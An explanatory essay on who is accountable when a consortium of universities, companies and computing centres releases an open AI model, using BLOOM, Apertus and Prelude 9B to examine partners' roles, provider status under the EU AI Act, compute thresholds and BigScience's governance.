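# Who is accountable when a consortium releases an AI model

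## What a model consortium is and what each party contributes

A model consortium is a group of independent organisations that build an AI model together, with or without forming a legal entity. Most build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can then answer questions, translate or write code. A model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step, and they store what the model has learned. Most universities, small firms and public institutes cannot pay for training alone, as a large technology company can, so they pool staff, data and grant money and train on a public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a report on an early model of this kind, gives a similar reason for the project: only well-resourced organisations could afford the training,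 and most researchers had no part in it.

Pooling the work also makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a model reproduces someone's medical history from its training text. One organisation collected that text, another trained the model, a third tested it, and the download page may name the consortium rather than any of them. Who should have noticed the problem, who has to fix it, and who compensates the person? If a single company had built the model, these questions would all go to that company. Consortium partners have to settle them among themselves, and a court or regulator may settle them differently.

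### The parties

A partner is an organisation that helps build the model. One of the partners, the coordinator, manages the project and deals with the funder on behalf of the others. The funder provides money or computing time. The computing host is the institution that runs the supercomputer. Other people download the finished model from a model repository, usually the website Hugging Face. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

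Three models serve as the main cases. BLOOM came from BigScience, a research collaboration that the company Hugging Face started in 2021. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Prelude 9B is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds.

| | BLOOM | Apertus | Prelude 9B |
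|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Hugging Face, with volunteers from over 250 organisations | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | 12 universities and research organisations, 6 companies, and computing centres |
| Coordinator | Hugging Face | EPFL and ETH Zurich jointly | Charles University, Prague |
| Funder | French state, mainly through a computing grant from its agency GENCI | CSCS (computing time), ETH Board, Swisscom | European Union (Digital Europe Programme), in part |
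| Computing host | IDRIS, a centre of the research council CNRS (Jean Zay) | CSCS (Alps) | CINECA (Leonardo) |
| Size, in parameters | 176 billion | 8 billion and 70 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Release | July 2022 | September 2025 | early December 2026 |

The list of partners oversimplifies who took part. Le Scao and colleagues count more than 1,200 people who registered with BigScience, and hundreds of them contributed to something it released. They joined as individuals, and it is not obvious that their employers were partners. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) announced the model on 12 July 2022 and credited Hugging Face with starting the project and the CNRS, GENCI and the French research ministry with supporting it.

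The announcement of Apertus on the website of Swisscom, the telecommunications company that helped fund the work, names three institutions. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists people from ten, including the University of Zurich, IST Austria and the law firm Vischer. A contributor's employer may not have signed a contract with the other institutions, so an outsider cannot tell from the longer list what each institution is obliged to do.

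OpenEuroLLM publishes its list of partners, which includes Charles University and the German company Aleph Alpha. Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates the project, so Sedlák told Czech readers in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* that Czechs had led the model's development. The release date is slightly uncertain, since KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) gives 3 December, while GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 December.

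### What each party controls

To work out who could have prevented a problem, it helps to ask who controlled the data, the training run, the test results, the weights, the publishing account and the money. Titles like "partner" and "coordinator" give little indication of this.

The partner that prepares the training data decides what it includes. The Apertus team left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied those opt-outs to older collections of web text as well. It also filtered out personal information. The resulting 15 trillion tokens are too many for anyone to read, so the other partners depend on the filtering scripts and spot checks. Outsiders depend on what the consortium publishes. GeekRadar reported that when Prelude came out, OpenEuroLLM had released the data for the main phase of training and was still preparing the data for the last phase.

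Two parties share control of the training run. The partner that launches it chooses the settings and saves intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. The computing host decides who gets an account on the machine and for how long, and keeps the machine running. Training BLOOM took 384 graphics processors about three and a half months, and one or two of them failed each week. The host and partner must stay in close contact to keep such a run going, but the host's staff don't need to know what text the model is learning from. The machine's owner can be a third party. For example, GENCI owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS operates it. A project can also have more than one host. OpenEuroLLM (2026) announced in March that it had secured time on four machines of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme.

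The organisation that tests a model sees the results first, and it may not be the one that decides on release. A consortium can also publish a model before testing is finished. OpenEuroLLM put checkpoints of Prelude online during training, and said on the accompanying page that evaluation was ongoing and that the files were research material, unfit for production. The finished model carries a similar warning. It is a base model, which only continues text, and OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* states that the model has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. A further version is due within weeks.

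The weights were first stored on the host's systems, where the training partner could copy them. All three consortia then published them as open weights. Anyone can now download and run them, and no party controls the copies.

The publishing account remains controllable, though it is easy to overlook. Whoever holds the login can upload a corrected version, rewrite the documentation or take the files down. The repository's operator can also remove a page. BLOOM, Apertus and Prelude are all on Hugging Face under project names (bigscience, swiss-ai and openeurollm), so the address doesn't show which partner holds the login.

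The funder can attach conditions to a grant and stop paying if the partners break them, but it seldom works on the model itself. OpenEuroLLM states in a disclaimer on its website that the content is "the sole responsibility of the OpenEuroLLM consortium" and does not necessarily reflect the EU's opinion. The disclaimer places responsibility on the consortium as a whole, not on the funder or any one partner.

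### Who decides in practice

The best evidence on how such projects make decisions comes from interviews. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They started from 250 much-downloaded models on Hugging Face and added several community-driven projects they knew of, because the list contained none. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher coded each transcript by theme, a second reviewed the codes, and the team sent its findings to the interviewees for checking.

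They found five ways of organising the work. In a company-led project, such as Meta's Llama, the company makes the final decisions and outsiders mostly join after release. A single research institute can lead in much the same way, though it relies on donors and partners. At AI Singapore, which belongs to a university, most outside contributions need a contract first. Several institutes can also share a project, typically around a joint grant, as in OpenGPT-X, a German project of ten organisations under the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Its grant agreement fixed each partner's role; TU Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. The remaining two forms are grassroots projects with many volunteers, sponsored either by a non-profit such as EleutherAI or by a company. BigScience was a company-sponsored project, and Hugging Face made the final decisions.

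Neither Apertus nor Prelude was in the sample. Both look most like OpenGPT-X, and Fraunhofer IAIS is also a partner in Prelude, so the shared-grant form is probably the most relevant to European consortia.

The five forms describe reasonably well who holds authority, but they don't show how common each arrangement is. Linåker and colleagues acknowledge that they picked well-known, successful projects and interviewed only developers. One of the four researchers also works at Hugging Face, which sponsored two of the projects and distributes models as a business. Most relevant to accountability, the researchers found it striking that responsible AI practices and safety, apart from copyright and data licensing, were "largely absent" from their findings. This may partly reflect the interview guide, which covered collaboration, motives and governance but had no separate part on safety. Still, developers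 discussing who governs a model could naturally have mentioned who decides that it is safe to release.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. He argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejected an excuse common in these cases, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone, and then nobody is responsible. Even without bad excuses, the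 individual faults put together may not account for all the harm. He therefore proposed appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation works and to correct it or recommend corrections, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. These overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, though Thompson conceded that knowing it well can make them less independent.

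Unlike a government department, a consortium has no head who can give orders to all of its partners, which makes oversight harder. A coordinator manages the schedule and the reporting, but the other partners remain separate organisations with their own directors and lawyers, and nobody can appoint an overseer for all of them unless they agree.

### An invented consortium and the four kinds of accountability

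Suppose that University A coordinates a project, company B trains the model and start-up C prepares the data. A public agency funds the work and a supercomputing centre hosts the training. A, B and C hold shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the project, while the agency and the centre hold none. The model appears on a repository under the consortium's name. However, C's filter missed a batch of patient records, B trained the model on them without checking the data, and the published model outputs one patient's diagnosis to strangers.

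*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on language model applications, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. Roughly, the actor must explain its conduct, and the forum can judge the explanation and act on it. The scheme has a single role for the provider, the party that supplies the model. In a consortium, several organisations share that role, and they face at least four different forums.

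A regulator looks to the party that has legal duties under the statute. Under the EU AI Act that is the "provider", broadly the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If A is the provider, the regulator can demand documents from A and fine it, even though the faulty filter was C's.

The origin of the mistake matters much more between the contract partners. A and B can complain that C delivered bad data, and the funding agency can ask whether the project did what the grant required. If cleaning up costs €1 million and the partners agreed to split such costs by share, A pays €500,000, B €300,000 and C €200,000. If they agreed that each pays for its own faulty work, C owes the whole sum, which a start-up may not have.

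The patient signed none of these contracts, so the percentages do not bind them. In court they have to show a harm and connect it to a defendant. They will look for a defendant with money, which is probably the university or the company rather than the start-up, regardless of who was most at fault.

The public, including users, journalists, researchers and the taxpayers who fund the grant, can criticise a consortium or stop using its model, but needs information to do so. Open projects are unusually good at providing it. OpenEuroLLM, for example, published code, training logs and evaluation results along with Prelude's weights. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn against mistaking this for accountability, since transparency on its own is "publication without consequence". A researcher could find the patient's records in C's published data, work out how they reached the model, and still not know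 which of the three partners has to remove them.

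## Deciding which party is the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, so the partners need to know who the provider is before they release anything. Ideally, they would know before anyone collects the training data, because the provider will later have to account for that data. The partners can use a contract to arrange their roles so that one of them fits the legal definition, but the contract does not decide the question by itself. The European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, will look at what the partners actually did.

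### The definition in Article 3(3)

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an individual, company, public authority or any "other body" that builds a general-purpose AI model, or has one built, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away.

Nearly every partner in a consortium develops some part of the model. In the earlier example, start-up C prepared the data, company B ran the training and University A coordinated the work. But a provider must place the model on the market under its own name as well as develop it, so a partner that does its share and leaves the release to someone else probably isn't a provider.

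The Act's definition of a provider covers bodies that have a model developed, so it can include those that do no technical work. Poland's PLLuM language models are an example. According to OPI PIB's *PLLuM*, a page from one of the institutes that built the first version, six organisations did the work on behalf of the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs, which supervises the project and owns all the results. IS PAN's *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models* confirms that the ministry also commissioned the newer models. When three of these came out in May 2026, the ministry listed itself as provider in the public summary of their training data, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026). A funder that only awards a grant is normally too far removed from the model to be its provider, but one that orders a model and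 publishes it as its own can be.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and under Article 3(10) the supply must be "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main source on how to read these terms, gives a first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing on the market. BLOOM, Apertus and Prelude all reached their users this way.

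### What the Commission advises consortia

The European Commission's guidelines contain one example about consortia, in which a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The Commission considers that the coordinator is usually the provider, but that the consortium itself might be, depending on the facts of the case. It does not give its reasons or list the facts that would decide the question.

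The preference for the coordinator is slightly odd given Article 3(3). Someone reading the definition literally would start with the consortium, since the release often carries its name. The coordinator is probably preferred because it has an address and a legal department, which the consortium itself may lack.

It is also unclear who counts as the coordinator. In a grant-funded project, the title usually goes to the partner that deals with the funder, which is largely an administrative job. Charles University describes OpenEuroLLM as co-led by its own coordinator and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI. If people at another organisation make the technical decisions, the coordinator may have legal duties for choices it did not make. The Commission insists on assessing each case individually, so a coordinator could argue that it is not the provider, but it would be unwise to count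 on winning.

The guidance is more definite about repositories. An organization that develops a model and uploads it to a repository hosted by someone else is the provider. Hugging Face therefore does not become the provider of Apertus or Prelude by hosting the files. It does list itself as the provider of its own small model, SmolLM3-3B. The provider of BLOOM is harder to identify because Hugging Face also led that project.

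The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a consortium that disagrees with them should at least record its reasons.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still appear to be the current version. The official download page dates them 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, gives 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these are probably slips, since the threshold it describes is the one from 2025. The Act itself changed in July 2026. Mayer Brown's account of the amendments covers later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and several smaller matters, but mentions no change to the definition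 of a provider. The Commission intends to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, so it makes sense to check its website again shortly before a release.

### An ordered test

The partners can work through the following questions before they publish a model.

1. **Is it a general-purpose AI model?** Estimate the training compute. Above 10^23 operations, a model that generates language normally counts as one.
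2. **Will the release place it on the EU market?** A public download normally does. A model that stays inside the project for research does not.
3. **Whose name is on it?** Look at the model card, the licence, the announcement and the repository account, which may not agree.
4. **Did that party develop the model or have it developed?** If it only hosts the files or lends the computer, it is not the provider.
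5. **Does that party exist in law?** Look for a registration or a founding statute. If there is none, the coordinator is the first candidate.
6. **Are several candidates left?** The partners should agree on one and then make the release match the agreement, with the same name everywhere.
7. **Is the provider outside the EU?** It may have to appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with the authorities on its behalf.

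The answer then goes into the public summary of training data, which has a field for the provider's name and contact details.

In the invented case, the model appeared under the consortium's name. If the consortium is only a contract between A, B and C, University A is probably the provider. A would have to publish a summary of data that C collected and answer the Commission's questions about a training run that B managed. If B had instead published the model as its own product, with the others' consent, B would be the provider, and A's role as grant coordinator would matter little.

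### The compute thresholds

For a language model of the usual design, 6 × parameters × training tokens gives a good estimate of training compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Prelude, this gives 6 × 9.095 billion × 10 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of 10^25 |
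|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9% |
| Prelude 9B | 9.095 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 5.5% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | 70 billion | 17 trillion (text only) | 7.1 × 10^24 | 71% |

All of these exceed 10^23 operations, the threshold the European Commission chose because it is roughly the compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even at 10^24 operations, but none of the models in the table is that narrow. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

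The upper threshold, 10^25 operations, matters more to Apertus. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider loses every open-source exemption and takes on further duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 23.8 trillion tokens. Apertus 1.5 was also trained on images and audio, which the estimate in the table leaves out, but it seems unlikely that these added the almost 7 trillion tokens needed to reach the threshold. A successor with twice as many parameters, trained on the same text, would easily exceed it.

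### A consortium that is not a legal person

Many research consortia exist only as a contract between their members, and it is doubtful whether such a group can be a provider. Article 3(3) covers any "other body" as well as legal persons, and the Commission accepts that a consortium might qualify. However, the Commission has to send its questions and fines to somebody. EU competition law raises the same difficulty because its rules apply to "undertakings", which can consist of several companies. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must still attribute an infringement to a legal person that it can fine. If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission would still have to identify the organisations behind a consortium named in the provider field.

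Some summaries make the provider easy to identify. SpeakLeash's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for a Polish model called Bielik, lists a foundation as the provider and gives its court registration, tax and statistical numbers. The official form does not require these details and has no field for legal form, so a project can enter only its own name.

The provider of France's Luciole is less clear. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* credits the company LINAGORA and the OpenLLM-France consortium. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, which collects and grades training-data summaries, lists the provider as OpenLLM France in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. An outsider cannot tell from this whether LINAGORA answers for the whole consortium. Sometimes the first obstacle is finding a summary at all. AIAL had located 80 summaries and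 identified another 46 models that seemed to need one, but it could not find theirs. Most of those 46 came from single companies, including Google and Anthropic, so missing summaries are not limited to consortia.

Two organisations may release a model under both their names. Article 3(3) does not clearly rule out joint providers, but the Act does not explain how they would divide the duties. By contrast, EU data protection law requires organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data to agree on who handles which obligation, and to make the essence of that agreement available to the people concerned. Because the AI Act has no similar rule, two universities that publish a model under both names should probably assume that each owes all of a provider's duties.

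### Free releases and research

Universities often give their models away and see publishing them as part of research. They might argue that this is not a commercial activity, so they have not placed anything on the market and are not providers.

The definition covers supply free of charge, so the absence of a price does not settle the question. The Commission points to its Blue Guide on EU product rules (2022), where commercial activity means supplying goods in a business-related context. A non-profit body can do that too, depending on how regularly it supplies things, what the product is and what the body intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally fall outside. A doctoral student who uploads one experimental model therefore has a fairly good argument that the activity is not commercial, but the argument is much weaker for a consortium that includes companies and plans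 a series of models, especially if it advertises them to business. Charles University announced that OpenEuroLLM would build models "for commercial, industrial and public services", and Swisscom began offering Apertus on its own AI platform at launch.

The best support for universities is in a footnote. The European Commission had used several models below 10^23 operations as reference examples in its public consultation, but later dropped them because academic groups and other non-commercial actors had trained them only for research. It called them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act". This suggests that the Commission is not much interested in purely academic models. However, the footnote explains how the Commission chose its compute threshold and does not exempt anyone who exceeds it.

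The Act also excludes some research directly. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the first chapter as it stood after the July 2026 amendments, still contains these exclusions. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) covers research and testing before a model reaches the market. Both help a consortium while it is training a model. After an open release, the word "solely" becomes a problem, because the Apache 2.0 licence of Apertus and Prelude allows anyone to build a commercial product on the model.

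A research-only licence would strengthen a consortium's argument that the Act's research exemption covers its model, but the Commission does not accept such a licence as open source. If the argument failed, the provider would have to supply all the documentation from which open-source providers are exempt. For a large model, it is therefore safer to publish under an open licence and assume that the Act applies. The makers of Apertus and PLLuM evidently did so, since they completed the official summary. OpenEuroLLM did the same for Prelude.

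### Prelude 9B

Prelude generates text and exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of more than five, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose AI model. It launched in December 2026 but may have reached the market months earlier, when OpenEuroLLM put checkpoints online.

The compute formula gives a rough estimate of which checkpoints exceed 10^23 operations. OpenEuroLLM labels each checkpoint with its number of training iterations, and each iteration used about 8.39 million tokens. Prelude would have passed 10^23 operations after about 1.8 trillion tokens, near iteration 218,000. The checkpoint in OpenEuroLLM's sample code, from iteration 124,800, is below that threshold, at about 5.7 × 10^22. Uploading any checkpoint beyond iteration 218,000 arguably already placed a general-purpose model on the market. OpenEuroLLM can reply that it labelled the checkpoints research material, but the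 licence allowed any use. The timing matters because a provider must complete the training-data summary before the model goes on the market.

The first field of that summary should contain the provider's name. KIberblick reports that the summary accompanies Prelude's final model card but does not mention who the provider is. The earlier card lists the developer as "OpenEuroLLM", which is the name of the project. The model's main web page, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, has a grant number at the bottom but no registered entity.

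Under the Commission's usual rule, the provider is Charles University. The case for the consortium as a whole is weakened by its not being a legal entity, although its name is on everything and it accepts sole responsibility for its website's content. CINECA supplied only the computer and the EU supplied only part of the money, and neither published the model under its own name. If the summary names someone other than Charles University, that would be good evidence of what the partners intended, though the Commission could still disagree.

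### Apertus

The summary for Apertus is complete, but documents about the same release name different organisations. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, lists the institute as the provider, with a web address and an email address but no street address or registration number. EPFL's July 2026 announcement, *Apertus 1.5*, names EPFL, ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS as the organisations releasing the model. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) lists the provider as the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model.

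The Swiss National AI Institute is probably not a legal entity. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, ETH Zurich and EPFL created the institute, which operates the programme. In the use policy attached to the first Apertus models, the institute calls itself a partnership between the two universities. The policy also has users agree to protect ETH Zurich and EPFL, but not the institute, against claims from third parties, which would be strange if anyone could sue the institute separately. In a business directory, the institute describes itself as a partnership between the two universities' AI centres. "Partnership" can mean a registered firm or a loose agreement, so these descriptions do not prove that the institute has no legal status of its own, but none of them suggests an independent organisation.

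The two universities behind the institute do have legal personality under Swiss federal law, and CSCS belongs to ETH Zurich. The Commission prefers to treat the coordinator as the provider, but the universities run the project jointly, so this preference doesn't help decide between them. The most plausible conclusion is that both are providers. They could remove the doubt by adding a line to the summary that identifies the provider or providers.

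The provider is in Switzerland, outside the EU, so the summary should name an authorised representative unless the open-source exemption removes the need for one. It names none, and the field for the representative still contains the instruction from the European Commission's (2025) blank form that it is "only applicable if the provider is established outside the Union".

Apertus may well qualify for the open-source exemption, because anyone can use, change and redistribute it without paying. But AIAL found that users must give contact information to download version 1.5 from Hugging Face. The European Commission treats requiring personal data like requiring payment, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain. It does allow reasonable checks on who is downloading a model. So the exemption depends partly on what the Swiss universities do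 with the contact details. If they use them for anything beyond security, they may also need a representative and the missing documentation. Removing the form, or explaining its purpose on the same page, would be much easier than arguing about it.

In principle, a provider outside the EU can also avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider. Excluding the EU is of little use to a consortium that wants an open licence, since barring a whole region from using the model defeats the purpose of such a licence.

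### What an open-source provider must still do

The open-source exemption applies only to models without systemic risk whose licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute them, and the provider must not charge for any of this. The provider must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture and information on use. The European Commission interprets "information on use" to include at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means of building it into other systems. A provider that meets these conditions need not prepare the technical file for the authorities or the separate documentation for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it also needs no representative there.

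The remaining duties mostly concern training data. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, open-source providers must still:

- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the official form.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers. These duties require knowledge that a coordinator may not have if another partner collected the data. For example, the summary for Apertus 1.5 has a ticked box for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, but gives no details that AIAL could find of how they were used. Someone at one of the two universities presumably has that information.

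Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage only matters for organisations with a turnover above €500 million. It is unclear what counts as turnover for a university funded mainly by public money, but the maximum fine is at least €15 million in any case. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first Apertus models came out a month too late for this extension.

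The AI Office, the Commission department in charge of enforcement, has begun its work. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he has seen the process from their side. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help someone who finds a problem in a consortium's model but doesn't know which partner to approach.

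Providers can make their dealings with the European Commission easier by signing its voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign have to show another way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests. Neither the Swiss National AI Institute nor Poland's Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji had signed when it completed its summary. The ministry said it had not signed because of the formal structure of its project, and added that its own rules had matched the code's from the start.

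### California and New York

Two American states regulate the developers of the largest models, and they identify the responsible party differently from the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to whoever trains a "frontier model" or initiates its training, regardless of whose name is on the release. Training such a model takes more than 10^26 operations. In the invented consortium, California would start with company B, which ran the training, or with whoever initiated it, while the EU would start with University A. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 53 has no general exemption for universities.

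New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at developers of frontier models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. The exemption may not cover a company that trains a model with a university, so it might protect only part of a consortium.

Neither law currently applies to the European models. Apertus 1.5 used about 7 per cent of California's compute threshold, and Prelude used about 0.5 per cent.

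## How BigScience divided responsibility for BLOOM

BigScience released BLOOM three years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so it never had to name a provider, which would have been difficult. BigScience described itself as neither a consortium nor an incorporated entity, and its organisers divided the work by subject among volunteers. Most tasks had a group in charge, but it is hard to say who was responsible for the finished model. The answer now matters because BLOOM's provider, if it has one, must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027.

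### How the project started

The idea came out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, according to *BigScience* (2022), a paper by Akiki, Pistilli and five other participants. The three discussed what AI researchers could do with Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 graphics processors, and soon settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most such models in private, without oversight from outside researchers or the people the models might hurt. GENCI granted the project's application for computing time.

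BigScience's *Introduction* says the founders took CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one of their examples. But CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with its own staff and budget, and BigScience had neither. Once more than 200 people had joined, the project became a research workshop, a format that BigScience's *Short history* describes as one of the most inclusive and flexible available.

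This makes it hard to know where to send a complaint. A company has directors and a registered address, and a consortium usually has a signed agreement and a list of members. Someone with a complaint about BLOOM would instead have to pursue individual participants, their employers or the founding institutions. Akiki and colleagues could trace only 365 of the more than 1,200 registered participants to something the project released. In BLOOM's model card, its documentation page, BigScience (2022) states that all collaborators were volunteers or had an agreement with their employer, but does not specify which applied to whom. GENCI and IDRIS could reply that they only supplied the machine. The remaining founder is Hugging Face, which did more than the others to get the model finished.

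### Committees and working groups

BigScience grew from 10 working groups to 30. They covered data sourcing, model architecture, engineering, evaluation, law and ethics, and many other subjects. Each had at least one chair, who kept the work moving and moderated discussions. The groups aimed to decide by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise before going ahead.

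BigScience's *Organisation*, a planning document from early in the project, describes the formal powers. Wolf was general chair. A scientific steering committee consisted of all the participants, about 260 at the time, and could give only non-binding advice. A second committee represented the institutions around the supercomputer and could, by a two-thirds vote, veto decisions on how the project used the machine and what data went onto it. It was the only committee in the document with a veto, and that veto did not cover publishing the finished model.

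Deadlines made it difficult to decide by consensus. The computing grant set the deadline for the training data, so groups that should have worked one after another had to work at the same time. When a decision couldn't wait, Hugging Face often put some of its own resources into the problem. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded otherwise. Two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, managed the programme, and most discussions took place on the company's own Slack, a workplace chat service. This is consistent with Linåker and colleagues' interviews, in which they heard that Hugging Face made the final decisions, although the planning document didn't give the company that power.

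### Why the organisers stayed informal

The organisers discussed several times whether BigScience should become a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff. They decided against it partly because setting one up would have taken too long, and partly because an informal project was easier to join. Researchers at companies could take part without much oversight from their employers. Joining an established consortium would have required approval from one manager after another, which the organisers feared would kill people's enthusiasm.

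These were good reasons for a project with a fixed slot on a supercomputer. But informality made BigScience quick to assemble partly because participants avoided an approval step in which an employer would have considered what its staff were doing and what it might owe if something went wrong.

Akiki and colleagues also report that some companies found it harder to join because their lawyers had a lot of influence and there was no legal entity to deal with, and that BigScience could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as licensing fees. Every task depended on volunteers' motivation and the time their jobs left them, which is a weak basis for a duty that lasts for years, such as answering complaints.

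In a survey at the end of the project, participants rated the collaboration highly, but they rated communication between working groups much lower than communication within them. When asked what they would do differently, most wanted a bit more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier. Only 24 people answered, about 2 per cent of those who had registered, so the survey is weak evidence of what participants as a whole thought.

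### Evaluation and release

Several evaluation groups shared the testing. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) described the plan in *Social Context of LLMs* in late June 2022, shortly before training ended. Anyone in the workshop could propose a test, and participants held a hackathon to put the proposals into a common format. The groups would run the tests during and after the last phase of training. Some tests examined how the model represents language internally, some measured its performance on tasks such as summarising, and others looked for harmful biases. Jernite and colleagues warned that the bias tests could reveal bad cases but not show that a bias was absent. They also argued that release decisions should rest on an extensive understanding of the model's capabilities and behaviour.

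The timetable left little time to gain that understanding. According to the model card, training was due to end on 5 July 2022, a week before GENCI announced the model. If it ended on time, the evaluators had only that week with the finished model. They could have started earlier on intermediate checkpoints, which the engineers kept every 5,000 training steps, but not on the final weights, which came from step 95,000.

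According to a warning in BLOOM's model card, BigScience removed most of the model's early evaluation scores because they were incorrect. The warning adds that the release was made "without the approval of the evaluation working group", which could conceivably refer to the model but more likely refers to the scores. Either way, the evaluation group had some claim to approve what was released, and whoever published without asking it is not identified in the card.

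The remaining scores on the card come from HumanEval, a test of Python programming, on which BLOOM solved 15.5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. These scores also needed correction, and in August 2022, a month after the release, Muennighoff (2022) replaced the earlier set in *Correct HumanEval scores* because the evaluation had left end-of-text markers in the model's code. The correction was small and public, and it shows that volunteers did fix mistakes they noticed. But anyone who had downloaded the model in July to compare its programming ability with another's was using the wrong numbers.

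It is also unclear who decided to release BLOOM. Akiki and colleagues name nobody, and perhaps nobody made a separate decision to release it. The project had aimed to publish a model from the start. The BigScience (2022) licence is dated 19 May, nearly seven weeks before training was due to end. BigScience held its closing workshop on 27 May, so the organisation was already winding down when its model came out. Many people had prepared the release, but none of them seems to have been responsible for considering whether to stop it.

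### Data governance

The data governance group advised on the data for BLOOM and designed an international organisation to look after such data permanently. Institutions in it would provide data, host it, or both. The principles in BigScience's *Data Governance* included a right of individuals and groups to control whether public resources include their language data. But Le Scao and colleagues report that the project could not fully establish the organisation before training began. Without it, no permanent body was responsible for upholding that right.

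The short-term advice had more effect. BigScience asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission to use their text. It also kept its 498 sources separate until the last stages of processing, so that participants could trace where a text had come from. It published 223 of the sources after considering their licences, privacy risks and any agreements with the original custodians. Researchers who want to study the other 275 must apply through a sign-up form.

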